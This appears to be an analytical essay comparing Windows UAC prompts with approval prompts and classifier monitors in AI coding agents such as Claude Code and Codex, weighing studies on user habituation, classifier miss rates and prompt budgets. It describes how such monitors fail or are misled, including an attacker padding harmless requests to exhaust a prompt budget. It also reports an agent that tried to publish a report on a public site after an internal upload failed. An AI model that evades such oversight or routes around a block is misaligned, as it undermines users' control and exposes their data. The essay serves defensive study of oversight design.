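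Sophos tested the default setting without comparing it with Always notify, so the result does not show that the missing prompts were to blame. Many of the samples would probably have run silently under Always notify too. *Microsoft: "Malware Authors Really Hate UAC"* (James, 2011) reports that Joe Faulhaber of Microsoft's malware research group said most malware authors decided to "go around it" when UAC arrived. They placed their programs in the user's own folders and ran them with ordinary rights. Such programs never request elevation, so even the strictest setting produces no prompt for them.

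This supports DeVaan's view that prompts had a limited effect on malware already running. Faulhaber added that it was now very difficult for malware to get administrator rights, which means UAC had achieved part of its purpose.

Windows 7 looks better when compared with earlier versions. In the figures BeyondTrust relayed, 3.8 in every 1,000 Windows 7 computers had an infection, half the Vista rate and about a quarter of the 15.9 for Windows XP. Windows 7 showed fewer prompts than Vista and had fewer infections, so any harm the new default did to security was too small to outweigh the system's other advantages. Those advantages could have been considerable, since Windows 7 came with a newer browser that warned about unsafe downloads, and its users may have had newer computers and more up-to-date software. But the Windows 7 infection rate had risen by about 30% in six months. BeyondTrust,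 which sells software for managing administrator rights, took this as a sign that malware authors were adapting.

Microsoft's data from 2011 come closer to isolating UAC's effect. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reported that on one recent day, UAC was off on nearly 23% of the PCs on which the company found certain dangerous types of malware. In late 2007, UAC had been off in 12% of the consumer Vista sessions Microsoft examined. If UAC was still off on 12% of all computers, and if every owner had turned it off before the infection, computers with UAC off had about 2.2 times the infection rate of the rest.

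The second condition is false, because several common families of malware turned UAC off. If UAC had no effect on infection, 12 of every 100 infected computers would have had it off before infection. Malware would then have to turn it off on only 11 of the other 88, or one in eight, to bring the total to 23. The 12% baseline is also doubtful, because it counts sessions rather than computers and predates Windows 7. If fewer people turned UAC off once it prompted them less, the true baseline was lower and the excess among infected computers was larger.

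If turning UAC off does raise the risk of infection, a quieter default could make people safer by giving them less reason to turn it off. To measure that benefit, Microsoft would have had to record each computer's UAC setting before it became infected, and then compare the benefit with any harm from silent elevation.

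## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to carry out software tasks. It reads code, edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. Some of these steps could delete work or expose private data, so the agent asks the user for permission. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked before every file write and every shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing a folder to erasing it. To fix one bug, an agent might install a library, edit three files, run the tests, correct a mistake and run the tests again, which makes seven requests. A session with longer tasks can produce dozens. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds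 I have to click something".

In Windows, one approval covered everything an installer did until it finished. Coding agents request approval for single steps, but a step can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Vista's prompt for setup.exe likewise didn't show what the installer would do. Of the study's 290 user reports, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

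### Approvals, bypasses and standing rules

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and 97% by August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Windows administrators had approved 89% and later 91% of elevation prompts. Anthropic suspected, as Fathi had, that many users were approving reflexively, though it accepted that most requests were probably safe. The approval rate alone cannot distinguish reflexive approvals from considered ones.

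The share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Anthropic did not explain the fall. Newer models may have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or users may have paid less attention. Standing permissions should have raised the share, because they remove prompts that users always accept.

Users responded very differently to plans, in which Claude Code writes out what it intends to do before it changes anything. They rejected 39% of them. Many of these rejections were probably requests for a revision, since the button for rejecting a plan is labeled "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Users also see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task. The 39% is good evidence that people pay attention to plans, but it does not show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

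A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, while UAC was off in 12% of the Vista sessions Microsoft examined in late 2007. Both figures count sessions rather than people. Some people who stop answering prompts still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records of Claude Code use in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

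Other users kept the prompts but exempted certain commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A rule can be narrow, such as one for a code-formatting tool, but many users allowed any command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program and therefore do almost anything.

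Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules like "python". It did not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access. If they are only of those with a rule, about half did.

OpenAI found the same habit among users of its agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of the company's internal users allowed all commands starting with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that launches Codex with its checks off. These users wrote the overly broad exemptions themselves, whereas Microsoft had feared that installers would add themselves to a list of exempt programs.

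### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also ran a planted-prompt study, hiring 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

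Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. A classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because their danger was less obvious.

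Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this drop, but the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic did not report how many testers were in each group or whether it timed the planted prompt randomly. Fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the result, since total refusals would have been about 179 instead of 143 if every tester had refused at the early rate.

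The 13.6% falls between the two detection rates in the Canadian study of UAC, which were about 39% for the unrelated planted prompt and 5% for the one shown during an installation. Anthropic's planted command resembled the installation prompt because it interrupted work that the tester had started and that regularly required approval.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the study's outcome. It published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default, and promoted the change as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. The research company recorded the answers, but Anthropic published only a short account of the method, which does not list the commands or explain who chose them.

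The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code or files of their own to lose. They might have read the prompts more carefully on a project they cared about. It is also unclear how well they understood shell commands. They are "paid professional testers" in the article but "developers" in its chart, as described by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

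Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 13.6% may have been random refusals. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse all prompts, they were better than chance at recognising danger.

These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful, but the gap is very large. Even if people working on their own code refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

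### What independent studies found

Developers describe their own behaviour more favourably. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default, and these groups could overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers thought the true share was probably higher.

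The survey also suggests that developers judge requests much as Windows users did. About two-thirds were less likely to allow an action that did not fit the task, and 64% checked unexpected requests more closely. But an agent's worst mistakes can fit the task, such as a command that deletes too many files when a user asks for old ones to be cleared away. More than three-quarters said they took extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would help here if they did so consistently.

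Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the proportion ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code does not protect against a command that deletes a database or exposes a password, because such an action may not appear in the code.

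Among these developers, 70% of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

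Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code have changed, less often approved four of the more dangerous types of action without review, though they may simply be more careful people. All these answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey too quickly.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured approvals directly and found a much higher detection rate than Anthropic did. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group answered a prompt for every action. In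 the second group, an AI model approved eight safe actions and participants decided on the other ten. The third group set rules in advance for whether the assistant could take each of four kinds of action freely, only after asking, or never.

| Design | Average prompts | Prompts for unwanted actions approved | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
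| AI model screens the actions first | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants who saw every prompt refused 60% of the unwanted actions, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language and included the recipient or the amount of money. Seven in 18 requests were unwanted, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one unwanted request in what could be a long run of harmless commands. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, which may have made them more cautious.

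Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly nine in ten people who saw every prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they had not requested but might have welcomed. Only about one in five let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. Microsoft had hoped that Windows 7 users would concentrate on the prompts that remained, but Yan's second group refused slightly fewer unwanted actions than the first, even though seven of its ten prompts were for such actions. The third group did even worse. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

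The experiment was a poor test of fatigue, however. Participants in the first group spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, so they had little time to tire. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who does tire, and finds that asking for approval of more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Because that result doesn't come from an experiment with people, it doesn't show how quickly fatigue sets in.

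### Replacing the user's approval

Anthropic released an alternative, auto mode, in March 2026. In this mode, Claude Code first checks each action against a set of rules instead of asking the user about it. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead immediately. So do actions covered by the user's narrower rules, but auto mode ignores broad rules such as those for "python". The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, where developers normally keep a record of every change and can undo it.

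The classifier reviews the remaining actions, including most shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to allow something it should block. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reviews the same information and reasons through the decision.

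When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer method, whereas Vista returned only an access-denied error. An agent that receives a reason can often finish the task another way, which makes a mistaken block less disruptive. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, and the run ends if no one is there to answer.

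Windows 7 decided whether to prompt based on who had made a program. Auto mode decides whether to allow an action based on what it would do and whether the user authorised it, so it can allow a command in one session and block the same command in another.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. At these rates, an agent would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both.

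The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full classifier missed 17%, or about nine actions. With a sample this small, the full classifier's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. UAC users made a similar mistake with the planted prompt during an installation.

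The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the study with paid testers, compared with 17% of real unwanted actions. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real unwanted actions can look like a reasonable way to finish the job. Anthropic had also improved the classifier in the meantime. After a two-week test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's project, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

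Independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from harder cases in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the limits on what the agent could touch were not. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not review. Of the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

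Ji and colleagues do not think their 81% contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their tests focused on a weakness Anthropic had reported, which was judging how far the user's consent extends. They also tested the version available by early April, before the later improvements. Their result shows that the failure rate depends heavily on how clearly the user sets limits, but it does not predict how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

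Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, however, and may have reserved manual approval for riskier tasks. An AI model rated the harm. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often such actions occur in either mode overall.

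### Codex and other designs

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run commands without asking. It asks only when an action would go outside the sandbox, for example to reach the internet. Users can then approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Microsoft had refused to allow the second option in Vista.

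In April 2026 OpenAI introduced Auto-review, a mode in which a separate agent decides on approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

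The two companies' results are similar. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. The first figure is measured against the users' decisions, so if some of those approvals were careless, a few of the refusals in that sample may have been improvements. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

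Other products reduce the number of decisions or shorten them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the coding agent Devin asks users to approve a plan instead of each step, while the agent Manus by default asks whether to allow an action without giving any context. Prompts for single commands are the most common design and usually show only the raw command. Plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding about developers who inspect diffs, and may help explain why Claude Code users reject so many plans and so few commands.

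### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. At first, large organisations and customers using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn auto mode on. Anthropic later made it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the next week, on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

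Users can return to manual approval or write rules that force a prompt for particular actions. Those who had already chosen a different default keep it, though Claude Code may show them a single prompt offering to switch. Organisations that Anthropic has configured for American health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. A project's settings file cannot turn off the permission checks, and the classifier's standard rules block an agent from changing its own permissions. Critics of the Windows 7 beta wanted similar protection for the UAC setting.

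Anthropic states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it instead of reviewing sensitive operations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agreed that constant approval requests do not make people safer, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He called for more independent testing, particularly of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. In the meantime, he planned to work on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

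## Applying a prompt budget to an agent session

A coding agent could apply Microsoft's two-prompt threshold by showing the user no more than two approval prompts in a session. But that threshold marks the point at which people became irritated, and they may have started answering badly long before or after it. A prompt budget's effect on the safety of an agent's work depends on what each prompt is likely to prevent and on its drawbacks. The model below compares these benefits and drawbacks, but it is only an illustration, with assumptions that keep the arithmetic short.

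### When a prompt is worth showing

In the model, an agent asks for approval only if

*q* × *L* × *d*(*k*) > *c* + *A*

- *q* is the chance that the user would not want the action.
- *L* is the loss if the unwanted action goes ahead. (In the earlier formula for the approval rate, *L* stood for the share of legitimate requests.)
- *d*(*k*) is the detection rate after *k* earlier prompts, or the chance that the person refuses an unwanted action.
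- *c* is the cost of the interruption, including the time it takes to answer.
- *A* is the attention lost for later prompts, measured as the extra loss to expect because the person will answer them less carefully.

Suppose an unwanted deletion would take ten hours to repair, and answering a prompt takes eight seconds, the average in Yan's experiment when participants saw every prompt. If *A* is ignored and the person refuses 17% of unwanted actions, the prompt is worth showing when the chance that the deletion is unwanted exceeds about 1 in 765. If the person refuses only 5%, the chance must exceed about 1 in 225. A command that lists the files in a folder can do almost no harm, so *L* is close to zero and a prompt for it is never worth showing.

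Anthropic's testers refused 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If detection falls evenly between those points, each prompt lowers the rate by 0.24 percentage points. In a run of 50 equally risky actions, the first prompt has a 17% chance of stopping its action if that action is unwanted. But it also lowers detection at each of the 49 later prompts by 0.24 points, about 12 points in total, which cancels roughly 70% of the gain. A prompt for a harmless command lowers later detection by the same amount without preventing any harm.

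The cost *c* varies too. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) score each question an agent asks as one unit for the interruption, plus up to one if it is hard to read and up to one if the agent could have avoided it. People comparing pairs of conversations with the same number of questions agreed with the score 75% of the time about which had taken more effort. On this scale, a prompt that shows a raw shell command would probably score higher than one that describes the action in plain language.

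Medical software provides field data on how attention falls. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. If detection fell at that rate, it would drop from 17% to 5% after three or four prompts instead of 50. However, the study compared clinicians with one another rather than earlier and later reminders within a visit, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

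Clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share they had already seen for the same patient that year, while the number of patients they saw made no difference. An agent that repeatedly asks about the same kind of command may therefore use up the user's attention faster than one that asks the same number of varied questions.

Detection can also fall when harmful requests are rare, which the model leaves out. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan. When targets become rare, the share that people miss can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%, mainly because they want more evidence before they report one. If people treat approval prompts similarly, *d* depends on *q* as well as *k*. Removing harmless requests would then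 help both by reducing the number of prompts and by raising the share that deserve refusal.

### A session of 200 actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, nearly all of them harmless. Such a session is long but realistic, since *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

If the agent asks every time, the user sees 200 prompts. If the user's detection rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stays at 5%, the user catches 6.5% of dangerous actions on average. The average is about 5% if the rate drops to 5% almost at once, and 8% if it stays at 17% for the first 50 prompts before dropping to 5%.

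A filter can reduce prompts by checking each action first and asking the user only about those it flags. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would produce about 17 prompts in this session. Both stages together flagged 0.4%, which would produce about one prompt, within a budget of two.

An average of one false alarm per session still leaves some sessions over the limit. If false alarms occur independently, about 1 session in 21 would have more than two, close to the 1 in 24 that Microsoft measured with the Windows 7 default. False alarms probably cluster, as UAC prompts did, so some sessions would have many and most would have none. At the software company Gusto, according to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions included an action that the classifier blocked. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with only about 26 reviewed actions would have a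 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Gusto's sessions may therefore be much shorter than 200 actions, or most of their actions may never reach the classifier.

A budget this small is feasible only with a precise filter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a weaker filter on 125 deliberately difficult actions. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 prompts and becomes less reliable with each one after that. Asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best setting let 42% through, which supports the idea that asking less can be safer, but it still prompted the reviewer for 80 of the 125 actions (64%). With a cap of two prompts, the weak filter would have had to decide on almost all the actions without the reviewer.

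### Who decides about a flagged action

Cutting 200 prompts to one solves the irritation problem, but its effect on the session's safety depends on what happens to the actions the filter flags.

| Design | Prompts for harmless actions | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about every action | 200 | 5–8% |
| The first-stage filter flags actions and the user decides | About 17 | 14–16% |
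| The full filter flags actions and the user decides | About 1 | 14% |
| The full filter flags actions and refuses them by default | 0 | 83% |

The full classifier caught 83% of the real unwanted actions in Anthropic's test. If the user makes the final decision and refuses 17% of the unwanted actions that the classifier flags, the two together stop about 14% of all unwanted actions (17% of 83%). If the system refuses flagged actions by default, it stops 83%.

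The first-stage filter catches more dangerous actions than the full filter, about 93%, but it shows the user 17 prompts instead of one. The user tires a little over those 17 prompts, which roughly offsets the advantage, so switching to the full filter removes 16 interruptions and leaves safety almost unchanged.

Anthropic's study with paid testers gives a similar figure. The classifier and the tester both rejected the dangerous command in 137 of 1,053 cases, or 13%.

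Refusing by default blocks about one harmless action in the example, and the agent can often finish the task another way. With the first stage alone, it would block about 17. The 83% also depends on the work. On the ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues chose, the classifier caught only 30% of the dangerous actions it reviewed. Refusing by default would then stop that 30%, while leaving the decision to a user who refuses 17% would stop about 5%.

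People might judge one prompt per session much better than they judge dozens. If they refused 39% of the dangerous actions they were shown, as Canadian participants did with the unrelated UAC prompt, the filter and the user together would stop 32% of all dangerous actions. They would stop half at the 60% refusal rate that Yan measured, and 73% at the 88% rate among people who had been told to look for malware. All of these are below the 83% that the filter would stop by itself. A user who sees only flagged actions cannot catch anything the filter missed, so asking the user cannot be safer than blocking every flagged action. The user can only help by allowing harmless actions that the filter wrongly flagged.

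DeVaan's threshold does not help to choose among these rates, because it measured only irritation.

A new session may not restore much attention either. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to divide cases between a person and an AI model. The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then tires with each further case, but starts fresh in the next session, with an initial accuracy of 80% or 90% in the plotted examples. By contrast, Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. They may not have recognised the danger, or they may have learned to approve prompts before the study began.

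Code review provides more direct evidence that such habits last. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The reviewers may have learned what agents do well, so higher approval doesn't prove that they missed more faults. But a limit that resets each session would do little about a habit that develops over months.

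Planted prompts might help keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one display in ten. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays known to contain a T and told students afterwards that it had been there. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind was larger when that kind appeared more often in the added displays. Planting fake deletions might therefore do little to help people notice an agent sending a password to a public site.

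Planted prompts would also measure the detection rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends them for this purpose, and suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. But each planted prompt is another interruption, and one per session would roughly double the number of prompts in the 200-action example, so it makes more sense to plant them only occasionally.

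### Where to spend the prompts

Microsoft faced versions of these problems with UAC, and some of its solutions carry over to agents.

A system can save the user's attention by removing the need for a prompt, as Microsoft did when it stopped requiring administrator rights for tasks such as changing the time zone. An agent can do the same by working in a sandbox or on a copy of the files, where a mistake is easy to undo. This lowers *L*, the possible loss, so the session is safer even if the user is inattentive. Codex already does most of its work in a sandbox.

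Removing a prompt because users always approve it is riskier. *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes adjusting the filter using records of what reviewers always approve. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not a preference. A system that learned from such approvals could permanently exempt an action that users had approved out of careless habit. They also suggest that prompts could show whether an action can be undone, which would help users decide where to focus their attention.

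An agent can also combine several requests into one by asking for approval of a plan before it starts, much as Windows 7 merged the prompts for file operations. In the model, this counts as one interruption, while the expected loss from all the steps counts towards the benefit of asking. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, so they at least engage with the plans.

However, a long plan is harder to read. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues score a question as harder to answer if it bundles several requests. The agent may also depart from the plan, so the system has to compare later actions with the plan and ask the user again if they go beyond it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. The swapped setup.exe that Russinovich described was an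 earlier case of the same problem.

The remaining prompts should depend on an action's consequences, whereas the Windows 7 default depends on who made the program. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent system in which a language model judges whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful. The agent asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, but not before it enters an ordinary search. It also asks when the model's judgment is uncertain, so frequent uncertainty could quickly use up a small budget.

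A system can be more selective without losing much usefulness. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that RTBAS, a system that adjusts its checks to the estimated risk, prevented all targeted attacks in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%.

Consequences can be hard to see in a single action. An agent might read a password, write it to a file and then publish the file. The first two steps may be routine, and the third looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. A prompt for the third step should therefore show that the file contains a password. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

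Some prompts could ask what the user meant instead of whether to allow a command. One of Anthropic's agents, told to "clean up old branches", tried to delete branches on the shared server when the user might have wanted to delete only local copies. The classifier often misjudges this kind of consent, but the user knows what they meant. Asking "Delete the shared copies too?" lets the user answer without having to interpret the deletion command. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues rate a question as valuable only if the agent needs the answer, cannot find it elsewhere and can get it from the user.

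A change to the approval setting should always trigger a prompt, as Microsoft accepted for UAC in February 2009. In the model, *L* is very large for this change because it removes the protection from every later action.

But detection can be as low as 17%, so a prompt alone is weak protection if the agent asks for the change. It would be safer to refuse the agent and let users change the setting themselves. Anthropic already does something similar when an agent tries to send code or secrets outside the user's systems. The classifier is designed never to approve this, so users who want it have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

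Once the prompt budget is used up, the system should refuse further requests or keep them for later. Vista blocked elevations during logon and left some other requests in the taskbar until the user was ready. An agent could similarly add risky steps to a list, continue with work that doesn't depend on them, and show the user the list at the end.

A refusal has to cover a command's effect as well as the exact command, because agents try other ways to finish the task. When one of Anthropic's agents failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

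### Objections to a fixed number

Agent sessions vary too much in length for one prompt budget to suit them all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of ten actions would almost never produce a prompt, while a run of 2,000 would produce about eight. A budget of two prompts would almost never limit the first run but would run out early in the second.

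A person doesn't have more attention to give when an agent works longer. A long run therefore needs a better filter or a stronger sandbox more than it needs extra prompts, although eight prompts spread over a day may be easier to judge than eight in ten minutes. Microsoft counted a session as lasting at most a day, and a daily limit would suit agents that run for days.

How much review is needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Either rate would exceed a budget of two prompts in a long session, so a fixed limit would mean accepting lower reliability or giving such systems lower-risk work.

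Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tested fixed limits on how many questions agents could ask, using eight AI models on customer-service tasks. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36–73%, and the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. This is encouraging, but the agents averaged only 2.84 questions without a limit, the users were simulated, and most of the questions were about preferences. An agent that has run out of questions can guess a preference, but it should not take a dangerous action without approval.

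Risk also varies within a session, and a flexible rule can account for this better than one that asks about the first two flagged actions. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) studies officials who can override a limited number of automated recommendations. In that setting, the best rule is a threshold that depends on the time and overrides remaining.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose that an agent has one prompt left, three more requests will arrive, and the value of asking about each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The agent should ask about the first request only if its value is above 62.5, and about the second only if its value is above 50. If the prompt is still unused, the agent should ask about the third request whatever its value. The calculation assumes that the agent can estimate these values and knows how many requests will arrive, but real agents can do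 this only roughly.

When one person runs several agents, a separate limit for each agent doesn't keep the total number of prompts low enough. Five agents with 200 actions each would produce about four false alarms in total. Each agent would usually stay within a budget of two, but if false alarms were independent, the person would see more than two prompts about three-quarters of the time. The budget should therefore cover all of a person's agents together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the wider problem "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more activity than people can review. Wu and colleagues also cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, so detection may be lower even for the first prompt.

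A shared budget requires a way to choose among the agents' requests. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, show that scoring each request separately cannot always give the best order. In their example, one agent has an urgent question but could probably find the answer in existing records, and a second has a less urgent question that it probably could not answer alone. With only these two waiting, the person should answer the urgent question first. If a third agent is also waiting with a question that only the person can answer, the person should start with the second agent's question, because the first agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third.

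In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating requests had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules. They also found that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits. They concluded that people should not judge agents only by how rarely they ask. They assumed the person's answers are always correct, so their model covers delay but not careless approval.

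The most serious objection to a prompt budget is that it could hide the one request that matters. An attacker could cause this by triggering harmless requests until the budget runs out. But unlimited prompts have the same weakness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated an attacker who hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

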